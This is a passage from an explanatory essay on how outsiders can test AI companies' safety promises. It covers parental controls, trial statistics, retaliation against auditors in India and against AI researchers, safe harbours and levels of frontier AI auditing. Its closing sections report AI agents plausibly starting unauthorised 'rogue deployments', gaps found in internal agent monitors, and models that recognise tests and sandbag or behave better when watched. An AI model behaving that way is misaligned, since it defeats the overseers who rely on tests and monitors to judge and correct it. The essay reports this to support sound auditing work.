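OpenAI's explanation fits most of the evidence just as well. The accounts without alerts were new, while those with alerts had a long history and plenty of time to finish linking. Common Sense Media found that some of the new accounts had been linked for more than three hours. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, writes on the institute's behalf that alerts failed "well beyond that window". The new accounts that had been linked that long matter most for judging OpenAI's explanation,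 but the published results don't give their number.

Testers could settle the matter with another test, in which they link several accounts, use them only for homework for a week, and then bring up a crisis. If no alerts came, the linking delay could not be the reason. Even if OpenAI is right, a parent who linked the accounts after a worrying evening would have had no protection for the first few hours and probably wouldn't have known.

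The two sides also disagree about what OpenAI had promised. Parents can set Study Hours, during which ChatGPT is supposed to tutor their child instead of doing the homework. When the testers deleted "@study" from the start of a message, as a teenager could, ChatGPT completed every assignment. OpenAI told Fried that it had designed Study Hours to be flexible, not to be a lock. On its help page, OpenAI says only that new chats *start* in Study mode, so the control worked as documented, though many parents would expect more.

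A similar problem affects the test of age prediction, which is meant to move teenagers who registered as adults into teen mode. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to 19-year-olds, writing about puberty and middle school and eventually claiming to be 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the stated age in its replies but never switched the accounts. OpenAI says a prediction can take up to two weeks, so the test was too short to show that the system fails. It did show that a 13-year-old could spend at least a week without the full protections.

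ABC News reports that Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates. The group doesn't seem to have gone easy on OpenAI here, but a funder could still influence which products the group tests or how often.

### Designing a fair test

A promise of "stronger protections" is too vague to test. Before starting, testers need to write down what the user will do, what should happen and how long they will wait. For example, they could write, "If someone using a 13-year-old's account asks for a suicide plan, the linked parent receives an alert within an hour." Anyone who repeats the test can then report whether the alert arrived in time.

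They also need to separate what the company promised from what would be good for users. In a later study of four social media platforms, described on a Social Science Research Council website, researchers checked whether each child-safety feature worked as described and whether a child could realistically use it. They classed 51 of the 86 features as failures. Separate totals for the two checks would show how many promises the companies broke and how many they kept in a way that was little use to children.

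A good test includes situations in which the control should not trigger. An update to OpenAI's *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar*, the Swedish page announcing its parental controls, describes the expanded safety notifications as "designed to be narrow" and not meant to cover fiction, gaming or political discussion. A system that sent an alert after every conversation would pass a test of only emergencies, but parents would soon stop reading the alerts.

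Comparison accounts help testers identify what caused a result. To find out what teen mode adds, testers could send the same prompts on the same day from two accounts that differ only in the registered age. If ChatGPT refuses a request from both accounts, testers cannot attribute the refusal to teen mode.

Chatbots can answer the same question differently each time, so one good or bad response proves little. For this reason, Common Sense Media often runs a prompt several times, as its *How we conduct AI risk assessments* explains. Long conversations need their own tests. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) found that the four chatbots it tested often handled a single clear question about mental health well but did much worse as the conversation went on.

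Testers should log the date, product version, device, location and settings for every run. For example, OpenAI announced eating-disorder alerts on 18 August 2026 but did not switch them on until 10 September. Someone who tested them on 9 September would have recorded a failure, even though the alerts were not yet on. The announcement may have misled parents, but that is a different complaint from a broken alert.

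Dates and prompts also matter when comparing studies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ChatGPT with 1,200 prompts and labelled more than half of the responses dangerous, according to FOX 29's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds*. Common Sense Media later found that ChatGPT usually refused the most dangerous requests. OpenAI may have improved the chatbot, but the groups also used different prompts and judged the answers differently.

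Studies that use real people have to allow for who volunteers. Mozilla's participants had chosen to install an extension for people with regrets about what YouTube recommends, and only about a third of those who had the new button ever used it. These volunteers may not be typical of YouTube's viewers, even though random assignment makes the comparison between buttons fair.

Researchers can partly correct for differences between volunteers and other users by weighting the results. In an invented example, a control fails for 10% of heavy users and 2% of light users. If 60% of the volunteers are heavy users, the control fails for 6.8% of volunteers. If only 20% of the service's users are heavy users, weighting the results to match gives a failure rate of 3.6% for the whole service. This works only for traits that the researchers have recorded. They may know how many hours a person watches but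 not how annoyed the person was before joining the study.

Test accounts avoid the problem of relying on volunteers, but adults posing as teenagers may write differently from real teenagers. Common Sense Media's testers also worked only from the San Francisco Bay Area, so their results may not hold for other countries or languages.

### How many trials a test needs

Suppose a safeguard fails once in every 100 attempts. The chance that it works on any one attempt is 0.99, and the chance that it works on all of *n* independent attempts is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times, or 0.99ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, testers need 0.99ⁿ to be no more than 0.05:

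*n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

So they need 299 trials. With only 100, they would have a 37% chance of seeing no failure and might wrongly conclude that the safeguard never fails. Dividing 3 by the failure rate gives roughly the number of trials needed, so a safeguard that fails once in 1,000 attempts needs about 3,000.

By the same arithmetic, if a safeguard passes all of 300 independent trials, testers can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 1% of the time in the conditions they tested. For a chatbot with a billion weekly users, even a much lower failure rate could affect many people.

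A small number of trials can show that a control seldom works. If parental alerts worked in half of all serious conversations, the chance of getting none in 12 independent tests would be about 1 in 4,000. Twelve such tests without an alert would therefore be strong evidence that OpenAI's alerts work less than half the time.

But the tests have to be independent. If none of the 12 accounts had finished linking, all 12 tests would have failed for the same reason and provided little more evidence than one. Similarly, running the same prompt 300 times provides a lot of evidence about that prompt but little about other ways a teenager might ask for help. It is better to vary the wording, the account and the day, and to repeat each combination a few times.

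Measuring a change takes more trials than spotting a failure. Common Sense Media's 201 prompts were enough to show that a 74% referral rate was well below 95%, since the margin of error is about 6 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of confirming a real drop from 77% to 74%, it would have needed about 3,200 prompts in each period. A volunteer group could probably run 300 trials in a weekend, but the 6,400 needed for both periods would require automation or a lot of help.

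### Promises that users cannot test

Users can check only what a product does in front of them. They can switch off the setting that allows OpenAI to train models on their conversations and confirm that it stays off, but they cannot see whether a conversation later ends up in the training data or whether the company has deleted a file from its servers. To learn how OpenAI handles teenagers' data, Common Sense Media had to rely on more than 31 policies and other documents.

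Prompts are equally useless for checking most of the promises in safety frameworks, such as guarding model weights, which takes inside access.

Other tests are possible but dangerous. Someone who wants to know whether a model will help with a biological weapon has to ask for that help, and the model could respond with instructions that nobody should have. Béjar's team faced a milder version of this problem with the two Instagram tools it left out. Companies can also ban testers' accounts or sue the testers.

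Most users also can't test for very rare failures. By the shortcut of dividing 3 by the failure rate, a safeguard that fails once in a million attempts would take about three million trials to test. The company may see that many real conversations in a day, so it could find a failure in its own records that outside testers would almost certainly miss.

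## Retaliation against people who audit

Someone who tests an AI product may lose an account or face a lawsuit. In India, people who checked how officials and contractors spent public money have been killed.

### The killing of Lalit Mehta

Lalit Mehta, a 36-year-old civil engineer, was secretary of Vikas Sahyog Kendra, a development group in the Palamau district of Jharkhand, in eastern India. In May 2008 he was helping volunteers from Delhi and elsewhere audit the rural jobs scheme under the guidance of the economist Jean Drèze. On 14 May, the day after the audit began, someone killed him as he rode his motorcycle back from the district's main town. According to the statement *Murder of Lalit Mehta in Palamau* (Balram, Drèze and colleagues, 2008), people had already tried to talk the team out of the audit.

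Several people had reason to want Mehta's work stopped. At a pond project worth 500,000 rupees, his volunteers found 108 names on the muster roll but only eight people who had worked, according to Down To Earth's *NREGA activists who paid with their lives Lalit Mehta (Jharkhand)*. They also found forged signatures in the payment register and job cards for ten villagers who had moved away long before. Mehta had received death threats because of such findings, according to *Lalit Mehta*, an entry in HRD Memorial's database of murdered human rights defenders.

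The killer had strangled Mehta and smashed his face. Police buried the body as unidentified the day they found it. His colleagues had to dig it up, and they recognised him by his shirt and slippers. His motorcycle, his phone and 12,000 rupees were missing, so the police called the killing a robbery.

On 31 May the district's commissioner and police chief reported that the killing had nothing to do with the audit. According to *Murder and worse* (Ramakrishnan, 2008), they accused Drèze of running a campaign to malign the administration and said his team had misled semi-literate workers into accusing two officials of taking bribes. They also suggested that Mehta's killers might have been after money he handled for his organisation.

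Eight public figures, including Aruna Roy of MKSS, published a rebuttal, reproduced in Law and Other Things' *NREGA*. They pointed out that the report gave the wrong date for the murder and ignored long interviews with Mehta's wife. The report cited an interview with his sons, who were one and three years old.

The two officials had an interest in denying the link, since the audit was examining their district. The timing makes the activists' explanation more likely, but it doesn't prove who killed Mehta or why. On 18 June, Jharkhand's chief minister asked India's Central Bureau of Investigation to take over the case and admitted that the state's investigators had made little progress. The prime suspect was found dead in January 2009, while the police were still treating the case as a robbery. HRD Memorial knows of no results since then.

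After the killing, Drèze held a public hearing where the team presented Mehta's evidence, and the volunteers resumed the audit. Maoist guerrillas, whose support the volunteers had not sought, circulated a leaflet that named several contractors as suspects and promised to kill those responsible.

On 7 June 2008 someone shot and killed Kameshwar Yadav, a member of a left-wing party who had challenged contractors on the jobs scheme in another part of Jharkhand. Drèze and his colleague Reetika Khera visited the area nine days later, and the party's magazine, Liberation, printed their account in *Murder of NREG Activists in Jharkhand*. Yadav had made one contractor return job cards taken from villagers, and had opposed others who used machines to do work meant for labourers. He had also caught two ration dealers selling subsidised salt on the black market. Drèze and Khera thought the killing might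 have grown out of an older dispute with these dealers, which his work on the jobs scheme had made worse.

### Village heads against the audits in Rajasthan

In Rajasthan, where the method began, village heads defeated the audits mainly through strikes, a lawsuit and political pressure. In October 2009, campaigners and the state government had worked together to audit every village in Bhilwara district, and had uncovered large frauds in the purchase of materials. They planned to repeat the audits across the state.

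The Hindu's *No guarantees anymore* (2010) describes how village heads reacted by going on strike and surrounding officials. The government took away their power to buy materials, and the protests grew. The village heads also went to the High Court, citing a rule that the central government had quietly added to the jobs law in December 2008. The rule let outsiders attend an audit only "as observers without intervening". The court halted the audits until the state followed this rule exactly.

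The state then held special audits of one village council in each district, which found irregularities worth 62 million rupees. In 2010 it announced audits of every village, this time with no outsiders. Each village assembly would appoint its own audit committee, but the village head chaired the assembly and could influence who checked the accounts. Even so, village heads boycotted the audits and village secretaries went on strike. Opposition politicians joined the protests, and the audits due to start on 26 August never began.

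The village heads had a reasonable point that residents have a better claim than visiting activists to decide what an audit concludes. Roy accepted this but argued that people with relevant evidence should still be allowed to speak, and a labourer who depends on the village head for work may need someone else to speak first.

Rajasthan set up a permanent audit unit only in September 2019. According to NIRDPR, India's national institute for rural development, the unit told a workshop in November 2020 that it had so far found 9.8 million rupees missing. The special audits of 2009 had found six times as much in a few dozen villages. The new unit was still recruiting auditors, so the smaller sum doesn't show that officials had become more honest.

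### Counting the attacks

No one appears to keep a systematic count of attacks on social auditors. The closest figures are for attacks on people who use India's right-to-information law, some of whom, like Mehta, also audit. Local groups supplied the figures in Human Rights Watch's *India* (2015). Jaffrelot and Nissa (2017) cite the National Campaign for People's Right to Information, and Front Line Defenders' *Statement-India* (2022) uses the records of the Commonwealth Human Rights Initiative.

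| Total up to | Killed | Assaulted | Threatened or harassed | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2015 | At least 45 | More than 250, including threats and harassment | Included with assaults | Human Rights Watch |
| September 2017 | 69 | 130 | 170 | Jaffrelot and Nissa |
| August 2022 | 99 | 180 | 187 | Front Line Defenders |

The groups may define an attack differently, so the table doesn't reliably show whether the violence is getting worse. Janata Weekly's *RTI Anniversary* uses a single list, from the Commonwealth Human Rights Initiative, in which attacks fell from 30 in 2017 to 13 in 2021. But the decline could be because fewer people asked dangerous questions or fewer victims came forward. The killings have continued, and Jovial (2025), in *Right Gone Wrong*, puts the number of dead activists at more than 100 in twenty years.

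Compilers of these lists also have to guess at motives. On 2 December 2026 a gunman killed Deepak Patil Chandori, an information-law activist and former village council president, at a wedding hall in Karnataka. Police arrested a state legislator's son and three other people, according to Star of Mysore's *RTI activist shot dead by BJP MLA’s son* (2026). Kava and Raju report in *RTI activist shot dead by BJP MLA’s son had accused MLA* that Patil had accused the legislator in July of diverting donations meant for a temple. Both headlines present the son as the killer, but no court has tried the case, and nobody has established that Patil was killed because of the accusation.

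The counts of attacks and information requests in India are not enough to work out the risk to a person who files a request. The Commonwealth Human Rights Initiative estimates that Indians file about 5.5 million requests a year, and it has recorded an average of about 28 attacks a year, or one for roughly every 200,000 requests. But the risk may be high for someone who asks for a contractor's bills, even though it is low for someone who asks about a delayed pension. Nobody knows how many requests are of the more dangerous kind, or how many threats go unrecorded.

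These cases, and the cases involving AI companies and online platforms, are not enough to calculate a rate of retaliation. That would require a count of everyone who audited, including those who faced no retaliation, and a reliable way to find out what happened to each of them.

Few attackers seem to face punishment. Human Rights Watch found that police often fail to investigate, under pressure from politicians and others. According to Front Line Defenders, when police do investigate, they pursue only the immediate attackers, not the people behind the attacks.

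Activists can also be accused of crimes themselves. In June 2026 India's Supreme Court refused to protect Rakesh Kumar Behl from arrest over claims that he had obstructed roadworks in Punjab and injured the man supervising them. Behl's lawyer said that the case was false and that Behl had exposed corruption in the project. The judges had to decide only whether to grant bail before arrest, but The Pioneer's *RTI activism has become new business, says SC* (2026) reports that one of them asked, "Who are you to monitor the construction of all these roads?" Behl may have committed the offence, but the judge's question is still discouraging for anyone else who wants to inspect a road.

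### How fear changes the figures

Fear of retaliation can make a more corrupt village look cleaner than a less corrupt one. Suppose officials in one village commit 40 frauds and residents report 30. In a second village, officials commit 60, but residents are so frightened that they report only 12. A state that ranked the villages by number of complaints would praise the second and investigate the first.

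The same mistake can happen when comparing audits over time. If an attack on a witness halves the number of complaints at the next audit, the drop looks the same as if officials had stopped stealing.

At the 2020 workshop, Uttar Pradesh reported an average of four issues per village council, compared with 20 to 30 in Jharkhand and 20 to 35 in Tamil Nadu. *State-led Social Audits* (Pande, 2022) describes Uttar Pradesh as notorious for violent reprisals, so fear might explain part of the gap, though superficial audits could also produce a low count. Jharkhand's high figure suggests that villagers can start complaining again after a period of violence, at least when the state sends the auditors.

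Afridi and Iversen tried to get around the problem in Andhra Pradesh by looking separately at complaints from the audit teams, who had less to fear than the villagers. Physical evidence is better still, because nobody has to risk making a complaint. Olken's engineers, for example, dug holes in Indonesian roads to measure the gravel.

An experiment led by the economist Laura Boudreau, published as a working paper in 2023, suggests how much people may hold back. Her team surveyed workers at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer about harassment by their supervisors. For some workers, the survey recorded a random share of the answers as complaints, so a manager who saw a complaint could not tell whether the worker had really made it. The researchers knew the share and could subtract it. With this protection, reports of physical harassment rose to almost four times the level in an ordinary survey.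 A village audit could not easily copy the method, because its complaints name particular officials and sums, but the result is a reason not to assume that people who stay silent are satisfied.

MKSS used simpler precautions in the 1990s. According to Pande, it found supporters in each village who would watch for threats, filmed its hearings and told the police about them. Village heads tried to buy silence with money and alcohol but could not bribe everyone. Participants told Pande that nobody had physically harmed them, and she found no sign of violent reprisals after the hearings. This seems at odds with Mishra's account of Kot Kirana, where officials had used force on witnesses before the first hearing. Pande's interviews may also understate the danger, because people too scared to attend would not have been among the participants.

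Publishing the records would reduce the need to take such risks. If a contractor's bills are online, nobody has to risk threats by requesting them. Front Line Defenders points out that Indian law already obliges public bodies to publish much of what activists ask for. By contrast, a rule that the Indian government proposed in 2017 would have allowed an information request to be withdrawn if the applicant died, which Jaffrelot and Nissa warned would make applicants' work even riskier.

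### OpenAI's subpoenas

In the summer and autumn of 2025, OpenAI sent subpoenas, legal demands for documents, to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, including the Midas Project, Encode and the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI was then fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of its founders, who wanted to stop it from restructuring as a for-profit company.

Nathan Calvin of Encode said a sheriff's deputy delivered the subpoena to his home in August, while he and his wife were having dinner. It covered whether Musk was behind Encode, along with the group's communications about SB 53, a California bill Encode was then helping to pass. Tyler Johnston said the Midas Project's subpoena would have covered its dealings with journalists, congressional offices and former OpenAI employees about the restructuring.

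Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that several groups had begun campaigning against the restructuring after Musk sued, and that the company wanted to know who was funding them and whether they were working together. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block the restructuring. Encode and the Midas Project said they had taken no money from Musk.

The question about funding was fair in that lawsuit. Musk had given money to the Future of Life Institute years earlier, and a court might want to know if a party to a case was secretly paying for a public campaign. But a few documents would have answered it. The request about SB 53 is much harder to explain, because the bill had little to do with whether OpenAI could restructure. Calvin believes the company used the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. OpenAI denies this, and the breadth of the requests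 doesn't settle who is right, since lawyers often ask for far more than they expect to get. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

Whatever the motive behind it, a subpoena can harm a small nonprofit, which has to find a lawyer, search its files and worry about whether it can still promise sources confidentiality. Johnston also said that, because of the dispute, insurers refused to cover the Midas Project against claims over its publications. A group that cannot get such insurance may hesitate to accuse a large company of breaking the law.

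The subpoenas did not stop The Midas Project, which accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 in February 2026 and again in September. Nobody knows how many other people decided not to study AI developers after reading about the subpoenas.

### Facebook and X

In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers at New York University's Cybersecurity for Democracy, which later helped test Instagram's tools for teenagers. Thousands of volunteers had installed the project's browser extension, which recorded the political ads Facebook showed them and its stated reasons for showing each one. Researchers used these records to find political ads missing from Facebook's public archive.

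Facebook said the extension broke its rules against automated data collection and gathered information about people without their consent. The researchers answered that these people were advertisers, whose names already appear on their ads. Mozilla had reviewed the extension's code and thought it safe to recommend.

Facebook also suggested that a privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required it to act. Two days later, a senior official at the commission wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the settlement did not stop the company from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. The letter removed that justification, but Facebook may still have been sincerely concerned about privacy, even if the ban also spared it some embarrassment.

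The ban took away the researchers' personal accounts and their access to Facebook's advertising archive and CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking how posts spread. Losing that access also harmed other studies. A company that supplies researchers with their data can end a whole programme of work without going to court.

In July 2023, X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had reported that hate speech was flourishing on the platform under Musk's ownership. X accused the group of collecting posts in breach of the platform's terms and accessing a commercial database without permission. It sought tens of millions of dollars in damages, largely for advertisers it said it had lost.

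In March 2024 Judge Charles Breyer dismissed X's lawsuit, applying a California law against suits that aim to suppress speech. "This case is about punishing the Defendants for their speech," he wrote. A company may have a real complaint about how a researcher collected data, but X sought the money it lost when advertisers read the findings. X appealed to the federal appeals court for the western states.

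The court dismissed the case nearly eight months after X sued. The centre had lawyers and donors to support it during that time, but a student who had collected the same posts might have taken the report down after the first legal letter.

### US visa restrictions

Governments can punish researchers in ways that companies cannot. In early December 2025 the US State Department told consular officers to look more closely at applicants for skilled-worker visas who had worked in fact-checking, content moderation or online safety. Officers could refuse a visa to anyone they judged to have taken part in censoring Americans.

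On 23 December the department announced visa bans on five Europeans. Four ran organisations that study or oppose online hate and disinformation: Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon of the German group HateAid. The fifth was Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had promoted the EU's rules for online platforms.

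Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused the five of organising efforts to pressure American platforms into suppressing opinions they disliked. They rejected the charge, and European governments condemned the bans. Besides doing research, some of these groups help people sue or urge advertisers to leave platforms. A government may object to such campaigns, but it can do so in public or in court. A visa ban lets it punish a person without first proving the accusation.

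Ahmed already lived in the United States as a permanent resident, with an American wife and child. He sued, and on 25 December a federal judge temporarily barred the government from detaining or deporting him.

None of the five was banned for testing an AI model's safety, but Ahmed's centre had tested ChatGPT's advice to teenagers earlier in 2025. Many AI researchers in the United States are foreign citizens, and they could reasonably wonder whether a report on how a chatbot moderates political speech would count as research or as censorship. A company's promise not to sue would not protect them from a ban.

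### Whom the law protects

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) protects some of the people who might reveal that a developer has broken a promise. A developer may not punish a "covered employee" for disclosing that the company has violated the act, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe this, and can recover legal fees after a successful lawsuit.

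The protection is narrow in three respects:

- **Who:** covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer elsewhere in the company has to rely on California's older law, which protects employees who report violations of the law to the authorities.
- **What:** a catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. A filter that fails a few teenagers is nowhere near this.
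- **To whom:** the employee can go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The act gives no such protection for going to a journalist or a watchdog group.

Outside testers get none of these protections. Members of the public can report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. A user who lost an account after reporting an incident could not use the act's whistleblower rules to get it back.

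Whistleblower laws have these limits because they are designed to stop employers from sacking or demoting whistleblowers. An outside tester has no job at the company to lose, but can face a ban, a lawsuit or a demand for documents. A law that protected testers would have to deal with each of these threats.

A law to protect auditors can also go years without taking effect. India enacted a Whistle Blowers Protection Act in 2014, but the government had not brought it into force by August 2022, according to Front Line Defenders. Social auditors have had to depend on administrative orders instead. NIRDPR reports that the rural development ministry asked states to provide security for audit teams that requested it, and that Chhattisgarh issued orders to protect its teams.

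### Safe harbours for AI research

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who follow certain rules. In March 2024 researchers led by Shayne Longpre of MIT proposed one for AI testing, and hundreds of others signed an open letter in support. They proposed it because a good safety test often looks like misuse, so a company's automatic systems may close the tester's account.

In the legal part of the proposal, a company would promise not to sue over good-faith research that followed accepted rules, such as protecting users' privacy and giving the company time to fix a dangerous flaw before publication. The technical part would protect testers' accounts. Universities or other independent bodies could vouch for researchers in advance, so that the company did not pick only friendly ones, and anyone whose account it closed could appeal.

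Software companies have made similar promises to security researchers for years, and several AI developers had copied them by the time of the proposal. But those promises mostly concerned break-ins and stolen data, and it was often unclear whether they covered someone who showed that a model gave racist answers or dangerous medical advice. Longpre's group reported that OpenAI, after seeing a draft of the proposal, had widened its policy to include research on model safety.

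In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with outside security testers, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. A company that adopts the standard agrees to treat good-faith testing as authorised, to take no legal action over it and to waive terms of service that would forbid it. The standard covers only systems the adopting company controls, so a researcher has to check each developer's policy, and often each product's, before starting.

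Companies object that a safe harbour gives bad actors an excuse. Someone caught extracting instructions for a weapon could claim to be doing research. Requiring auditors to register in advance addresses much of this worry, but it excludes ordinary users who find a failure by chance and want to see if it happens again.

Under a safe harbour, the company usually decides what counts as good faith, and it can change the policy as easily as its safety framework. It also cannot authorise a crime, so a researcher who prompts an image generator to see whether it will produce sexual pictures of children may break the law if it does. A safe harbour would not have protected Encode or the Midas Project from OpenAI's subpoenas, because OpenAI did not accuse them of misusing its models and sent the subpoenas as part of a lawsuit against someone else.

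## Outside auditors with inside access

A safe harbour protects people who test an AI product from outside, but it doesn't give them access to the developer's test logs or to a model that only staff can use. The company has to grant that access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a profession of auditors who would examine such things and publish their conclusions, much as accountants do with a company's books.

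Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, founded AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, to promote audits of this kind. The proposal has 48 authors, not all of whom endorse every claim in it. Several work for organisations that test AI models or certify products, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. They know the practical problems well, and their employers could gain a lot of work if such audits became common.

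### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as a rigorous check by a third party with "deep, secure access to non-public information". By "frontier" they mean general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. The auditor verifies whether particular claims by the company are true, and evaluates its systems and practices against a standard, such as the law, the company's own policies or industry best practice. For example, a company that truthfully claims to have run one weak test would pass verification but fail evaluation.

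They want auditors to look at the whole company, because a finding about one product can be accurate and still mislead. A developer has many models, including research versions, versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. OpenAI never planned to release the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so an audit of its public products would have missed it.

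Some audits go much deeper than others, and readers need to know how far to trust each one. The proposal therefore sets out four AI Assurance Levels. Each level includes the access given at the levels below it.

| Level | Length | What the company opens up | Rough cost | When it might be feasible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; written statements; some internal documents and key staff | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
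| 2: moderate | Months at least | Samples of training and test logs; decision records; past incidents; staff from several departments; part of the model's inner workings | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3: high | Several years | Every model, system and decision; training data; internal messages about safety; full accounts of computing power | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
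| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; the hardware itself; surprise inspections by several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues call the costs very uncertain, and for the last two dates they assumed that large investments would begin soon after January 2026. They recommend Level 1, which matched the best existing practice, as a minimum for all frontier AI, and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Most of those companies should be able to afford a Level 2 audit, since $1 million is 0.2% of the yearly revenue at which SB 53's main duties begin.

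At Levels 1 and 2, an auditor can catch mistakes and sloppiness but is unlikely to catch a company that sets out to deceive. A Level 3 auditor should uncover most concealment. Level 4 borrows from arms control verification, and the authors think it might one day be needed to check an agreement between the United States and China.

### One claim at four levels

Suppose a developer says it tested a model before its staff used it. The public can't check this because outsiders can't see when the staff began using the model.

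At **Level 1**, the auditor would receive a copy of the model, a test report dated 3 March and a statement that staff got access on 10 March. The auditor could run separate tests on the copy and ask senior staff how the company approves a model. The auditor might conclude that the documents are consistent and that the tests found no glaring problem. But the auditor would be trusting the company that both dates are correct and that the copy is the model its staff use.

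At **Level 2**, the auditor could compare the two dates with samples of the logs, repeat some of the company's tests to check the results, and confirm that the copy matches the model in use. In this invented case, the logs might show that 40 engineers had been trying out the model since 27 February. The company could reply that a pilot doesn't count as use. The auditor would then have to judge what the claim meant, as the Midas Project and OpenAI did when they disagreed about "long-range autonomy", but both sides would at least know the facts. If the logs matched the dates, the auditor could confirm that the company had tested this model first. The paper's example for Level 2 is a similar conclusion.

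That still provides little evidence about the company's other models. The claim "We test every model before our staff use it" is much harder to confirm, because a single exception would make it false and the exception may be a model the auditor has never heard of.

At **Level 3**, the auditor could look for such models by accounting for the company's computing power. Suppose its chips can supply 100 million hours of work in a quarter, and its disclosed projects used 97 million. If training a powerful model from scratch takes 10 million hours, the remaining 3 million are too few to have trained one in secret. They might be enough to train an existing model further, which can also make it more dangerous. The auditor would also watch major decisions as they happened, and could report that no major model had gone to staff untested during the audit. This assumes that the monitoring equipment works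 and that nobody has tampered with it.

At **Level 4**, the auditors would drop that assumption. They would inspect the hardware, arrive unannounced and offer rewards to whistleblowers who reveal undeclared computing. They could then stand by the claim even if the company had tried hard to fool them, although a trick nobody had foreseen might still work.

For a promise about one model, moving from Level 1 to Level 2 brings most of the improvement. Levels 3 and 4 matter more for promises that something never happens, which include many of the promises people care about most.

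### What documents cannot supply

When a company gives an auditor a folder of documents, the company has chosen what goes into it. Suppose staff used 40 versions of its models last year, two of them untested. If the auditor picks 10 versions at random, the chance of including at least one untested version is 1 − (30 × 29) ÷ (40 × 39), or about 44%. If the auditor picks 20, the chance rises to 76%. If the company picks the versions, the chance may be zero, even if every document in the folder is genuine.

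Machines write logs as the work happens, so logs are better evidence of timing than reports written afterwards. Logs also contain things nobody thought worth reporting, such as OpenAI's alert of 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. An auditor reading the logs in early July could have asked why the test was still running. But a company controls its own logs and could delete some, so the highest level requires logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace.

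Staff can explain how a decision was really made. A completed release checklist doesn't show whether the safety team had two weeks or two hours to fill it in. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to find out who wrote a document and under what pressures. Factory auditors know well that managers can coach the people they put forward for interviews. The auditor should therefore choose whom to interview, and talk to engineers and product staff as well as the safety team.

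The auditor also needs access to the model as people use it. A developer can change how a model behaves without changing the model itself, by rewriting its standing instructions, loosening a filter or letting it use a new tool. Tests on a carefully prepared copy may therefore reveal little about the product. The auditor should also test the model without its filters, because they can hide what it would do if someone got past them.

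All this can change within days of an audit. If an auditor had approved OpenAI's repaired test environment on 6 July 2026, the finding would have been out of date within two days. Under the proposal, things that change faster would be checked more often: once or twice a year for management and safety culture, after each new release or serious incident, and continuously for the behaviour of models in use. Findings would lapse automatically when the facts behind them changed.

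Few people can do every part of this work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, separates technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how someone might attack them, from assurance professionals, who know how to examine a company's controls and evidence. An expert in one field can easily miss a problem in the other. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire specialists, for example in computer security or biology, and take responsibility for the whole audit.

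Even a skilled auditor with full access is of little use to outsiders without the right to publish. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has tried an arrangement in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and review private evidence. METR wrote a private report for each company. The company could decide which non-public evidence went into the public version but otherwise had no editorial control over that version.

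In the public version of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning agents running without permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down. METR thanked the companies for giving it more access and editorial independence than outside evaluators had received before, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. Readers still have to trust METR about any evidence that a company kept from the public, but they have more reason to do so because no company could rewrite the conclusion.

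METR also does narrower work. It reviewed the sections on misalignment and automated research in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and published the reviews in October and November. A reviewer in this position can spot a weak argument or missing evidence, but starts from the case the company has made for itself. Deeper access can reveal things that no document mentions. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) reported finding gaps in one of OpenAI's internal systems after three weeks inside the company.

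### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, a problem Olken's engineers didn't have when they measured gravel in Indonesia. The model might act more honestly than usual, or it might do badly on purpose to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, reports that Apollo Research, which had advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4, examined an early version of the new model. The model frequently remarked that it seemed to be in a test, so Apollo doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without many more experiments. Those experiments would have taken a long time, and Apollo gave no formal assessment.

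A good test result is less reassuring if the model might have noticed the test and changed its behaviour. Suppose, as an invented example, that one model in five has a dangerous habit, and that a test exposes the habit nine times out of ten and never raises a false alarm. A model that passes then has only about a 2% chance of having the habit. Now suppose that models with the habit recognise 80% of tests and behave well in those. The test then exposes only 18% of them, and a model that passes still has a 17% chance of having the habit, little lower than the 20% chance before the test.

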